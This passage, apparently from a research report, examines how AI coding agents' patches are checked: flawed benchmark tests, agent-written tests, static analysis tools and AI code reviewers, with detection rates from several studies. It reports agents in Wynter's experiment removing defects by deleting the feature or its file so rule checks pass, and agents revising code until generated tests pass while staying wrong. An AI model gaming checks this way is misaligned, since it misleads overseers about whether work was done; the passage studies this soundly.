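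Benchmarks also fail some correct patches, sometimes because the original tests are too strict. OpenAI selected 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which models had performed inconsistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to Wu and colleagues, the engineers found tests that accepted only one implementation and tests for requirements missing from the issue. Nafis found a different error in stored results from Defects4J, a benchmark of Java bugs. The records listed some patches as failures even though they exactly matched the developers' fix and should have passed. On bugs for which both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced exact matches, the records listed 33.5 percent of GPT-4's matches as failures and 2.5 percent of RepairLLaMA's.

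Developers don't always agree on whether a patch is wrong. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments for each patch. All five agreed on only 118. None of the developers maintained the projects, and maintainers might have agreed more often because they know what their software is for.

These objections cast more doubt on how many faulty patches passed their tests than on whether any did. The Navidrome patch, for example, violates a sentence in the request, and anyone can run the test that shows it. Most of the uncertainty is about patches that differ from the official fix on points the request doesn't specify.

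### Tests that models write for their own code

Agents usually can't run a benchmark's hidden tests, so they write their own, which may contain the same mistake as the patch. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing more tests won't necessarily help, since the same mistake can affect all of them.

In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025) report two cases in which a patch and the means of checking it seem to have shared a mistake. Working at Oracle, they had an older model, Llama 3.1, write both a patch and a formal specification of what the code should do. In the first case, a function that turns text into a number was supposed to return one type of number for text with a decimal point and another for text without. The model's patch always returned the decimal type. It still satisfied the model's specification,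 which required only that the number have the right value, and passed the benchmark's test, which tried only 4.5. In the second case, the model was supposed to fix a rule about letters at the end of a word, and both its patch and its specification were wrong.

Tao and colleagues had separate agents write the patch and the tests, to weaken the link between the two. The test agent worked from the issue and the original code and never saw the patch. The repair agent could revise its patch after a failed test but could not change the test. Both agents used the same small Qwen model. In one Django task, the first patch skipped a check when someone supplied an empty list, and the test agent's test exposed the mistake.

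Over all of SWE-bench Verified, however, the effect depended on how good the tests were. The repair agent solved 61.2 percent of tasks without tests from the other agent, 57.3 percent with tests by the same Qwen model, and 65.3 percent with tests by the much stronger GPT-5.6. Only 22 percent of the Qwen model's tests failed on the original code and passed on the official fix, as a valid test for the issue should. The rest presumably led the repair agent to work on the wrong problem or break patches that were already correct. After the researchers trained both agents for their jobs, the pair solved 72.6 percent of tasks, compared with 68.3 percent for the trained repair agent alone.

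Letting an agent revise its code until it passes such tests can also make a pass less informative. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks in which a tool generated tests from the issues:

| Model | First patches that passed the generated tests | Share of those that failed the hidden tests | Patches that passed after revision | Share of those that failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
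| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 21.8% | 251 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 33.0% | 198 | 35.9% |

After revision, 22 more patches from each model passed the generated tests. Correct patches made up only eight of those 22 for Claude and nine for GPT-4o, so most of the additional passes were incorrect patches.

None of these experiments shows how much of the problem comes from shared mistakes and how much from poor tests in general. Researchers could separate the two by applying Ghanem's measure of shared mistakes to a model's tests, one class of defect at a time. The tests in these experiments were often poor regardless of who wrote the code. On OmniCode, a model's tests had to accept the official fix and reject several incorrect patches. Sonwane and colleagues recorded success rates no higher than 25 percent in any of three programming languages, although they did not test the strongest models and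 limited spending to two dollars per task.

A larger benchmark called SWEPatchTest, which Wu and colleagues also review, gave a similar result. The best system's tests distinguished the original code from the official fix on 59 percent of tasks, but they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled incorrect one on only 9 percent of all tasks. Programmers often show that a bug is gone with a test that fails before a fix and passes after it, but such a test may still be a poor check on whether other fixes are correct.

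### How much the result depends on who writes the tests

Researchers have run different audits on the same patches, so the effect of the tests is easy to see:

| Patches | Audit | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 11,041 for SWE-bench Verified | UTBoost | 1.0% |
| | SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks with over-strict tests | 15.2% |
| | SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 19.8% |
| 2,931 for DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon | SWE-ABS | 8.5% |
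| | TestJack, examining each patch | 43.2% |
| | TestJack, examining a few patches per task and reusing the tests | 63.6% |

Like SWE-ABS, UTBoost used a language model to write extra tests, but it did not analyse which code mattered to each fix or check whether faulty versions of the fix could pass its tests. SWE-ABS rejected about 20 times as many of the same patches as UTBoost did.

The audits also disagree about which patches are wrong. On the three newer benchmarks, TestJack, which examines each patch, confirmed only half of SWE-ABS's rejections, and SWE-ABS rejected only a tenth of the patches that TestJack rejected. A cheaper version of TestJack reuses each test on every other patch for the same task, and the full version confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute that disagreement mainly to unclear requests. A figure such as 20 percent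 for the rate at which wrong patches pass tests therefore applies only to a particular pair of test suites.

Teams can't simply apply these audits to their own agents' work, because SWE-ABS, PatchDiff and TestJack all need an official fix to confirm the correct behaviour, and a new request has no such fix. The cost would also add up. Based on Yao and colleagues' figures, examining each patch on the three newer benchmarks cost roughly nine dollars in model usage.

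Many missing cases clearly get past tests, including both unusual inputs the agent didn't handle and places it forgot to change. The audits reveal much less about wrong assumptions, partly because of how they treat unclear requests. Suppose most models assumed the online shop stored its prices in dollars. The owner's request doesn't mention the unit, so under TestJack's rule the request would be at fault and the patches would still count as correct, even though the agents could have found the unit in the shop's code. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may share a misreading. When they do, the rule accepts the wrong assumptions that another AI model is least likely to catch.

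## Static analysis tools run on AI-written code

Unlike the audits, static analysis tools don't need an official fix or tests, so a team can run them on every patch an agent submits.

### How the tools find defects

The simplest tools match patterns in the source code. Semgrep, for example, checks code against a library of templates without needing to compile the program. One template might match any line that builds an operating system command from text a user typed, because an attacker could insert their own command.

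A type checker works out what kind of value each expression has and reports places where the kinds don't match. If the shop's export function takes a customer number and the patch passes it a name instead, the type checker reports the call. In languages such as Java and Rust, the compiler checks types, and a program with a type error won't build.

Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. Suppose a function returns a customer's latest order, or nothing if there isn't one, and the patch reads the order's date without checking that there is one. The tool traces the "nothing" to the line that reads the date and warns that this line may crash. Static analysis can therefore find some cases the code doesn't handle, as long as they lead to a failure that would be a bug in any program.

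None of these methods uses the request, so none would flag the shop's staff page, which is valid code for the wrong feature.

### Detection rates on real bugs

For *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel ran three widely used tools on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. The tools missed 95.5 percent of the bugs.

*A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test of six tools on 1,425 bugs. Each tool ran on both the faulty and the corrected code, and a bug counted as found if a warning disappeared after the correction. PMD found 10.2 percent of the bugs, SonarQube 9.5, Error Prone 7.6, SpotBugs 6.0, Infer 1.3 and Semgrep 0.3. Infer concentrates on memory problems and Semgrep on security, so their low scores are less surprising.

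Even these rates are too high, because a correction can remove a warning that had nothing to do with the bug. When the researchers counted only warnings whose category matched the bug's, PMD's detections fell from 146 to 8. Error Prone and SonarQube did best, with 12 each.

Most corrections were small, with 72.3 percent changing fewer than ten lines. Liu and colleagues examined 30 bugs that all six tools had missed. Nineteen depended on knowledge of a particular domain, seven arose only in very unusual circumstances, and four were errors of logic or algorithm. In one case, a date library could not read "29 February" because it replaced the year with a default that was not a leap year, and a general rule about code would not flag that default.

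However, these collections contain only bugs that got into a project's history, so they leave out most mistakes that stop a program from compiling. The tools therefore probably detect a larger share of all the mistakes programmers make than of the bugs in these collections.

### Planted violations of project rules

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested the tools on violations of project rules that a programmer can't infer from the code being changed. For example, a project may forbid code that handles data from importing code that handles web pages, or require a test with every new command. These violations resemble wrong assumptions, because an agent that doesn't look for such a rule may assume there isn't one.

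Wynter wrote 30 small pull requests for ten open-source projects and planted 31 defects in 25 of them. Most of the defects broke a project's rules, but a few were visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Nine free tools examined the pull requests with their default or standard settings. A tool got credit if it reported a relevant problem within three lines of the defect, or anywhere in the file if the defect was a missing test.

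| Tool | Defects in languages it covers | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler with Clippy | 10 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 31 | 2 |
| Pylint | 7 | 1 |
| SonarQube Community | 9 | 1 |
| Ruff | 7 | 0 |
| ESLint | 1 | 0 |
| clang-tidy | 12 | 0 |
| cppcheck | 12 | 0 |
| PMD | 1 | 0 |
| All nine together | 31 | 8 |
| CodeAssure, with each project's rules | 31 | 31 |

The Rust compiler did well because some projects had written their rules into their build settings. For instance, three of the planted defects made two packages depend on each other, which Rust doesn't allow.

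CodeAssure is a commercial checker from CodeAssure Labs, where Wynter works. It found all 31 defects, seven of them only in part. Its settings included each project's rules, including the types of rule Wynter had chosen to break. Wynter acknowledges that the comparison therefore shows the value of knowing a project's rules, not that CodeAssure is a better general tool. Real projects' rules may also be less complete. Semgrep and SonarQube accept custom rules too, but somebody has to write them.

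A team could take such rules from its own past reviews. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarises a study in which Mehrpour and LaToza turned problems that human reviewers had found into rules. They concluded that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of defects. That is an upper estimate, because a rule is easier to write after someone has found the defect. A rule that prices are in cents would help with every later patch that handles money, but a rule that "users" means customers might help with only one request.

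### What agents did with the findings

Wynter also asked three Claude models to repair the pull requests under two conditions. In the first, each model worked alone and had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the second, it had to fix the problems that CodeAssure reported. Wynter counted a repair only if it compiled and kept the new feature. CodeAssure's findings raised the repair rate from 26 to 69 percent for Haiku 4.5, from 46 to 90 percent for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45 to 93 percent for Fable 5.1. Comments from GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer, in its default configuration, made no significant difference for the two models that received them.

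Working alone, each model repaired defects visible in the code in at least 14 of 15 runs, but it repaired violations of architecture rules in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. Agents with CodeAssure also had different instructions and could make a second attempt, so the tool's findings may not account for the whole improvement.

Agents also removed defects by removing the feature. Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when working alone, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. A tool that checks only for broken rules would count this as a success, because a deleted file breaks no rules. CodeAssure separately checks for deleted files, and Fable never removed a feature this way while that check was on. When Wynter turned it off, Fable did so in 17 runs. Even with the check on, some agents kept the file but deleted the code in it that implemented the feature.

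Incomplete findings could make an agent's work worse. One pull request added a required argument to a function but left four calls without it, and CodeAssure reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the tool's report. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review also focused on the places it had flagged.

### Warnings in human and AI code

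Two much larger studies used static analysis to compare the defects that people and AI models introduce. Cotroneo and colleagues took about 507,000 Python and Java functions from GitHub and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each write their own version from the function's description and signature. The same researchers added about 280,000 C functions in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, replaced ChatGPT with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and used Clang-Tidy to check the C code.

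The share of functions with at least one warning depended as much on the model and language as on whether a person had written the code. In Python, 55 percent of functions written by people had a warning, compared with 39 percent for ChatGPT, 61 percent for DeepSeek and 62 percent for Qwen. In Java, Qwen had the lowest share, 27 percent, and DeepSeek the highest, 70 percent.

The types of warning differed more clearly. The table uses the researchers' adaptation of Orthogonal Defect Classification, in which "function" also covers the design of classes and objects.

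| Language | Human code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Interface, over 56% of warnings | Mostly assignment, especially unused arguments |
| Java | Algorithm, about 48%, including overly complex functions | DeepSeek: function 33%, checking 31%; more even for the others |
| C | Interface is a large class | Interface is a large class, but unused parameters are more common than in human code |

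An unused argument is an input that a function accepts but never uses. Pylint reported about 213,000 of them in Qwen's Python code and 27,000 in the human code. The researchers suggest that models copy arguments from the description or signature without using them in the function body.

These models are now old, and they wrote isolated functions instead of working as agents. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote code for 600 tasks for which the older models' code had triggered many warnings. Its code had 933 warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions, and the types of defect were similar.

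### How the rules determine the mix

The tools count only defects they have rules for, so these distributions are not a reliable measure of the mix of defects in the code. Pylint had 113 rules that the researchers classed under interface defects but only one for timing, which produced 16 warnings in more than 1.1 million Python functions. Programmers and models may have made many more timing mistakes, but Pylint had almost no way to find them.

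A single rule can also produce most of the warnings in a class. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python code (202,259 of 429,247) were about using parts of a program whose names start with an underscore, which marks them as internal. Programmers often use these parts on purpose. Without that rule, the interface share of human warnings falls from more than half to roughly a fifth, and human code has fewer warnings than DeepSeek's instead of more. In C, 96 percent of the interface warnings about human code came from a rule against neighbouring parameters of the same type. A caller could mix these up, but C's standard function for copying memory has them.

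Under the probability model, the mix of errors a tool reports can differ widely from the mix the agent makes. In the earlier invented example, the newer agent made 6 surface errors, 30 missing cases and 10 instances of misread intent. Suppose a static analysis tool finds 95 percent of the surface errors, 5 percent of the missing cases and no misread intent. On average, it will report 5.7 surface errors and 1.5 missing cases. Surface errors then make up 79 percent of the tool's findings but only 13 percent of the agent's defects. Someone who relied on the tool would conclude that the agent still made mostly surface errors.

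Some warnings point to a deeper error. Suppose the shop's owner wants customers to choose a start date for the export, but the agent's function accepts a date and ignores it. Pylint will report an unused argument, and a reviewer who follows up the warning will find the forgotten requirement. Pylint will not report an error if the function uses the date correctly but includes cancelled orders, which breaks the shop's business rule of leaving them out of its totals.

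Leaving code out can lower the number of warnings. The models' Python functions averaged 6.6 lines, compared with 12.8 for the human versions. The researchers think the models omitted error handling and unusual cases, although they did not test whether any of the functions worked. If they are right, some of the shorter functions had fewer warnings partly because they did less. DeepSeek returned no code for 19,612 of the Python tasks, so those answers could not produce warnings about unused arguments.

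The tools would miss most wrong assumptions whether Opus 4.8 or a person made them, so the similar results for the two don't show that they make equally many.

### What the tools still contribute

A check that finds few of the remaining defects can still be worth running if it takes little time. In Liu and colleagues' test on 1,049 Java projects, a tool took 65 seconds per project on average. Reading the warnings can take far longer. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that SpotBugs, set to show even its least confident warnings, located about 12 percent of a collection of one-statement bugs but produced more than 200 million warnings. A team would have to use a much smaller set of rules or have an agent sort through the results.

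General rules suit security better, because some patterns are dangerous in almost any program. In the Python comparison, Semgrep reported possible command injection, which lets an attacker run operating system commands, 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in the human code. Opus 4.8's code had at least one security warning on 28 percent of Python tasks, compared with 15.5 percent for human code. In C, however, human code had more of the most serious warnings than code from any of the three older models, mainly because of unsafe memory handling.

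Agents can also use these warnings to improve their code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) had four Claude models write programs for 26 tasks that invite security flaws, then revise them. Comments from an AI reviewer reduced the number of warnings by 42 percent, and adding the static analysis tools' findings increased the reduction to 57 percent. But Surikov measured the result with the same tools, so part of the extra improvement may come from agents writing code that avoids the warnings without being more secure. Between 15 and 22 percent of the revisions, depending on the model and set-up, triggered a kind of warning that the earlier version had not. Surikov did not test whether the revised programs still worked.

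Static analysis may also be one reason people now see so few surface errors, since agents can run a compiler and fix the errors it reports before submitting a patch. The agents in Wynter's experiment had no compiler, and when Wynter later built 851 repairs that had seemed successful, 13 percent of the Rust repairs and 5 percent of the C++ repairs did not compile. In Rust, the agents had called functions that didn't exist or broken the language's rules for running several tasks at once. Even Fable, the largest model, produced nine repairs that didn't compile when working from CodeAssure's findings.

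All the repairs in Java, TypeScript and Python did compile, so models can often avoid these errors without help. Python's result is weaker evidence because Python doesn't check types or most function calls before a program runs. Wynter did not test the same agents with a compiler, so the experiment can't show how many errors a compiler would have removed. Agents may still need these tools even if a team's checks rarely find anything in submitted patches, since the agents may have run the same tools before submitting.

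## Experiments with AI code reviewers

Unlike a static analysis tool, an AI reviewer can read the request and the surrounding code, and write and run its own tests. It could therefore recognise errors that no general rule covers, such as the one involving the shop's staff page. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well three recent models review patches that coding agents wrote.

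### Ninety patches at three levels of effort

The patches were for Django and came from public agent submissions to SWE-bench Verified that had passed the benchmark's tests. Shen and colleagues labeled them using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and later corrected some of the labels. After the corrections, 55 patches were labeled wrong and 35 correct.

Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch once each at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons, writes and uses tools before it answers. Each reviewer received the issue and the Django code with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement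 or a functional defect that mattered.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
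| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

(Fifteen reviews by Sonnet and Haiku gave no usable verdict, and the table counts them as rejections.)

Every model accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches at every setting. All three accepted fewer at high effort than at low effort. At high effort, Opus rejected 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only one that it had rejected at low effort. Shen and colleagues registered their hypotheses about Opus before running the reviews, but not those about the smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, so the results for those two are exploratory.

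For Opus, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort. Its medium and high settings disagreed on only three of the wrong patches. Sonnet and Haiku improved more between medium and high. High-effort Haiku rejected 27 wrong patches and medium-effort Opus rejected 29, but a Haiku review cost about a twelfth as much.

Opus sometimes accepted patches after hardly any checking. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, it answered without reasoning first. It accepted all 18 patches, six of which were wrong. It also ran no tests in 23 of the 90 reviews.

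How much such a reviewer helps depends on the share of patches that are wrong. Shen and colleagues report that SWE-ABS rejects about 17 percent of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Out of 100 such patches, medium-effort Opus would accept about 8 of the 17 wrong ones and reject about 5 of the 83 correct ones. Correct patches would then make up 91 percent of those it accepted, compared with 83 percent without review.

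Adding a second of these reviewers would help less than you would expect from their separate miss rates. If medium-effort Opus and high-effort Haiku missed wrong patches independently, they would have accepted about 13 of the same wrong patches, but they accepted 21. This excess overlap is the positive covariance in the probability model. In a separate analysis of all nine settings, differences between patches explained 56 percent of the variation in what reviewers caught, and the choice of model and effort explained 5 percent.

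Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product in which an AI reviewer checks each change, and Zhang is a member of the project. The results do little to promote this kind of product. More worryingly, Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, drafted the paper, and did much of the review classification described below.

### Defects that reviewers described and then accepted

A reviewer can approve a defective patch because it missed the defect, or because it noticed the defect and decided that it didn't matter. To distinguish these cases, Shen and colleagues had Opus and Sonnet classify all 495 reviews of the wrong patches by whether they described the defect for which the patch was labeled wrong. Of the 205 rejections, 146 described it, 23 described part of it and 36 gave some other reason. But 111 of the 290 acceptances also described it. In the online shop, for example, a reviewer might write that the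 export page crashes for customers without orders, but approve the patch because the request didn't mention those customers.

| Reviewer and effort | Described the defect and rejected the patch | Described the defect and accepted the patch | Described the defect, as a share of all 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 12 | 11 | 42% |
| Opus, medium | 21 | 12 | 60% |
| Opus, high | 22 | 14 | 65% |
| Sonnet, low | 13 | 12 | 45% |
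| Sonnet, medium | 18 | 9 | 49% |
| Sonnet, high | 22 | 12 | 62% |
| Haiku, low | 9 | 12 | 38% |
| Haiku, medium | 12 | 13 | 45% |
| Haiku, high | 17 | 16 | 60% |

Extra effort seems to have worked mainly by helping reviewers notice more defects. The last column roughly measures how often each reviewer noticed the defect. Opus described 23 defects at low effort and 36 at high effort, an increase of more than half. The share of described defects that led it to reject the patch rose less, from 52 to 61 percent. The smaller models followed the same pattern.

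People overseeing agents may therefore benefit from reading the comments on approved patches. High-effort Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and described the defect in another 14 that it approved, so someone reading both its verdicts and its comments would have been alerted to a problem in 44. We don't know how many false alarms this would add, because the researchers did not classify the comments on correct patches that the reviewers accepted. If those comments mention problems just as often, reading comments would not help a person tell wrong patches from correct ones.

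The rejections of patches labeled correct also suggest that the reviewers' main difficulty was judging which problems a patch had to solve. Of the 27 such rejections across the nine settings, 24 pointed to a real defect. In 18 cases the official fix had the same defect, and in five more the defect was outside what the issue asked for.

No person checked this classification. The models that classified the accepted reviews were also told that every patch was wrong, which may have made them too likely to count a vague comment as identifying the defect.

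### What the issues required

The labels may be too strict, because a stronger test can check for behaviour that the issue doesn't require, as with the 42-character limit in pytest. Shen and colleagues had Opus judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Of the 55 patches labelled wrong, Opus judged the behaviour clearly required for only 6, unclear for 14 and not required for 32. The other three had no failing test. The researchers had relabelled each of those as wrong after finding an input that the official fix handles and the patch does not.

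| Wrong patches accepted | Required (6) | Unclear (14) | Not required (32) | No failing test (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 2 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| Opus, medium | 1 | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| Opus, high | 1 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| Sonnet, high | 1 | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| Haiku, high | 2 | 7 | 17 | 2 |

If Opus judged the issues correctly, the reviewers did much better than the headline figures suggest. At medium or high effort, Opus accepted only one of the six patches that broke a clear requirement, and many of its other acceptances were defensible. But with only six patches, one miss is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

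High-effort Opus also accepted half of the unclear patches. If only the 32 patches in the "not required" group are excluded, it accepted 8 of the remaining 23 (35 percent), compared with 13 percent at low effort. With so few patches, that difference could be due to chance.

Opus, the main reviewer, also made all of these judgments, once for each patch, and had access to the overall results of its reviews. If Opus tends to read issues too narrowly, it will accept a patch that does too little and then report that the issue required nothing more. A person would have to repeat the classification to find out whether this happened.

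After the reviews, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels against written rules, and the changes also improved the reviewers' results. Three patches went from correct to wrong and eight from wrong to correct. Most of those eight had failed a test that depended on a detail such as the name of a helper function. With the new labels, the share of wrong patches that Opus accepted fell from 55 to 47 percent at medium effort and from 55 to 45 percent at high effort.

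The person who wrote an issue may have wanted the tested behaviour even if the issue didn't require it. The shop's owner, for example, never says that the prices in the spreadsheet should be right or that new customers should be able to open the page. A reviewer that treats everything unstated as optional will accept missing cases and wrong assumptions, however carefully it reads the code. The "not required" group may therefore contain both unfair tests and real failures to infer what someone wanted, and we can't tell from the study how many there are of each.

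### Fixes that Opus remembered

Django's code is public, and Opus had evidently seen many of the official fixes in training. Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the text of each issue and asked it to write the fix. Opus reproduced 67 percent of the lines changed in the official fixes that did not already appear in the issues, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all such lines.

One might expect a reviewer that remembers the right answer to spot wrong ones more easily, but Opus accepted more wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix:

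| Effort | Accepted when Opus reproduced the whole fix (28 wrong patches) | Accepted when it reproduced part of it (26 wrong patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 54% |
| Medium | 64% | 27% |
| High | 57% | 31% |

Opus may have accepted a patch because it looked like the fix it remembered, without checking whether the differences mattered. But the wrong patches for the issues it remembered best may also have been harder to catch, so the association doesn't show that memory caused the misses. The groups are also not very stable, as a second run of the memory test moved 9 of the 67 issues from one group to the other. Opus would have no fix to remember for a company's private code, and detection rates there could be higher or lower than for Django.

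### Detection rates by class of defect

Unlike the effort study, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports miss rates by class of defect, though for a different set of defects. The researchers took bugs that developers had fixed in SWE-bench Verified's projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced the faulty lines. AI reviewers then examined that pull request, and other AI models judged whether any review comment identified the bug.

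These issues predate 2024, so people rather than coding agents presumably wrote nearly all of the faulty code. The projects had also merged the code, so whatever review it received had not stopped the defects.

The best reviewers found about a third of the 174 known defects in the set. In the table, "one pass" means the model wrote its review in a single step, and "revised" means it then had to look for bugs it had missed and improve the review. Each figure is the average of the verdicts of three AI judges.

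| Group | Defects | GPT-5.2, one pass | GPT-5.2, revised | GPT-5-mini, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 144 | 31.5% | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Interface, integration and system | 19 | 21.1% | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Requirements, features and functionality | 7 | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |
| High severity | 56 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Medium severity | 105 | 25.4% | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Low severity | 13 | 20.5% | 25.6% | 30.8% |

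(The first three rows leave out three data defects and one memory defect. The last three rows cover all 174.)

GPT-5.2 found none of the seven requirements defects, the class closest to misread intent. This fits the idea that AI reviewers are bad at noticing errors of understanding, but seven defects are too few to establish it. A reviewer that found 36 percent of such defects in the long run, which is GPT-5.2's rate for structural defects, would miss all seven about 4 percent of the time. Pereira and colleagues draw no conclusions from groups of fewer than ten.

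The structural class contains 83 percent of the defects and includes missing paths through the code, faulty logic, wrong arithmetic and bad starting values. The crash for customers without orders would probably fall into it, and so would a simple slip in a formula. Because the class is so broad, the benchmark can hardly show whether reviewers find missing cases less often than slips.

The first version, *CR-Bench*, made more confident claims about defect classes. It reported that every reviewer missed the memory defects, and found this plausible because such defects usually show up only when a program runs. The second version labels just one defect in the set as a memory defect. *CR-Bench* also reported that reviewers did best on defects affecting performance and reliability, but the second version counts only two performance defects.

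The finding that the GPT-5 models detect severe defects more often has held up better because it depends on much larger groups. The first version also described low-severity defects as the hardest to find. In the second version, GPT-5.2 found low- and medium-severity defects about equally often, and GPT-5-mini found slightly more of the low-severity ones after revising its reviews.

### Which defects the benchmark leaves out

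CR-Bench-v2 provides even less evidence about errors of understanding than its small numbers suggest, because the way it was built excludes many of these errors. Pereira and colleagues describe an AI filter that discards a bug unless a reviewer could infer it from the code change alone. The filter might well discard the shop's price error, because the evidence that prices are in cents is elsewhere in the code. It would almost certainly discard the staff page, because the code is fine and only the owner's request shows that it is the wrong feature.

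The prompt in the paper's appendix applies a different test, which is whether the later fix corrected faulty behaviour that an earlier change had introduced. It excludes new features and enhancements. This version might keep the price error, but it would discard many requests to add something the original programmer had left out. Both versions of the filter remove a large part of the class in question.

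The tracing step probably also removes many omissions. To find the pull request responsible for a bug, the researchers traced the origin of the lines that the fix removed. If a fix only adds lines, there is nothing to trace, so the bug drops out of the benchmark. They also discarded any bug whose removed lines came from more than one pull request. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 174 remained after all these steps. The benchmark therefore measures how well reviewers find faulty code that is visible in a single change, and the detection rate for a more typical mix of defects could be lower.

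Its reviewers, however, were weaker than those a team could use today. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini are far behind the best current models, and the other two were small open-weight models. Except for one commercial product, the reviewers saw only the changed lines and the pull request's title and description, and could not open other files or run code. A current model with access to the whole codebase would probably find more than a third of these defects.

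The commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8 percent of the known defects, although on average the judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. A reviewer can evidently make many reasonable suggestions without finding the main bug. The usefulness ratings are also unreliable. One judge rated 96 percent of GPT-5-mini's one-pass comments as useful, while another rated 37 percent of the same comments that way. Human developers disagreed too. When three of them labelled 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 48 to 75 percent.

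### Longer instructions and stronger models

Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether more detailed instructions help an AI reviewer catch more defects. The study compared a one-sentence request to find defects with a review protocol of about 54 kilobytes, roughly the length of a long article. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reviewed 13 files containing 16 known defects, along with seven corrected files, using each set of instructions. A model from another company scored the reviews without being told which instructions had produced them.

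When only full matches with a known defect counted, Opus found 17 percentage points more of the defects than Haiku. Reviews with the long protocol found 6 points fewer than reviews with the single-sentence instructions, though that difference could be due to chance. When partial matches also counted, the protocol was 7 points worse, and Opus's lead was small enough to be due to chance. Three of the 16 defects went undetected under every combination of model and instructions.

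Kwon's own protocol had seemed to do better in an earlier experiment, where reviews with the protocol fully matched 2 of 8 defects and reviews with a simple prompt matched none. When Kwon repeated the comparison three times in separate sessions with blind scoring, the protocol matched 6 of 24 and the simple prompt 5 of 24. Results from one set of reviews of a few defects can easily disappear on repetition, and the effort study's sample of six clearly required patches is about as small.

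Kwon's result is compatible with Wynter's finding that agents did better with a project's rules. Those rules contained facts about the project that the models lacked, whereas a general protocol mostly contains instructions for reviewing. A reviewer that doesn't know the shop stores prices in cents won't learn it from being asked to check correctness, security and maintainability in turn.

### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

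OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI reviewers on their own code and sell them to others. Their published figures mostly cover how often the reviewers comment and how developers respond. Neither has given a detection rate for each class of defect.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46 percent led to code changes, compared with 53 percent of its comments on people's pull requests. Within OpenAI, pull request authors acted on 52.7 percent of its comments. The rest may have been wrong, unimportant, or correct but ignored. None of these figures includes defects the reviewer missed.

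OpenAI chose to accept fewer detections in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that people stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a defect early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the reviewer finds a call to `write_spreadsheet`, which doesn't exist, the code will almost certainly crash, and the comment is worth nearly 55 minutes. For the staff page, suppose the reviewer estimates a 15 percent chance that "users" meant customers. The comment is then worth 9 − 5 − 8.5 = −4.5 minutes, so the reviewer should not comment. With these invented numbers, it should comment only when the chance of a defect is at least about 21 percent.

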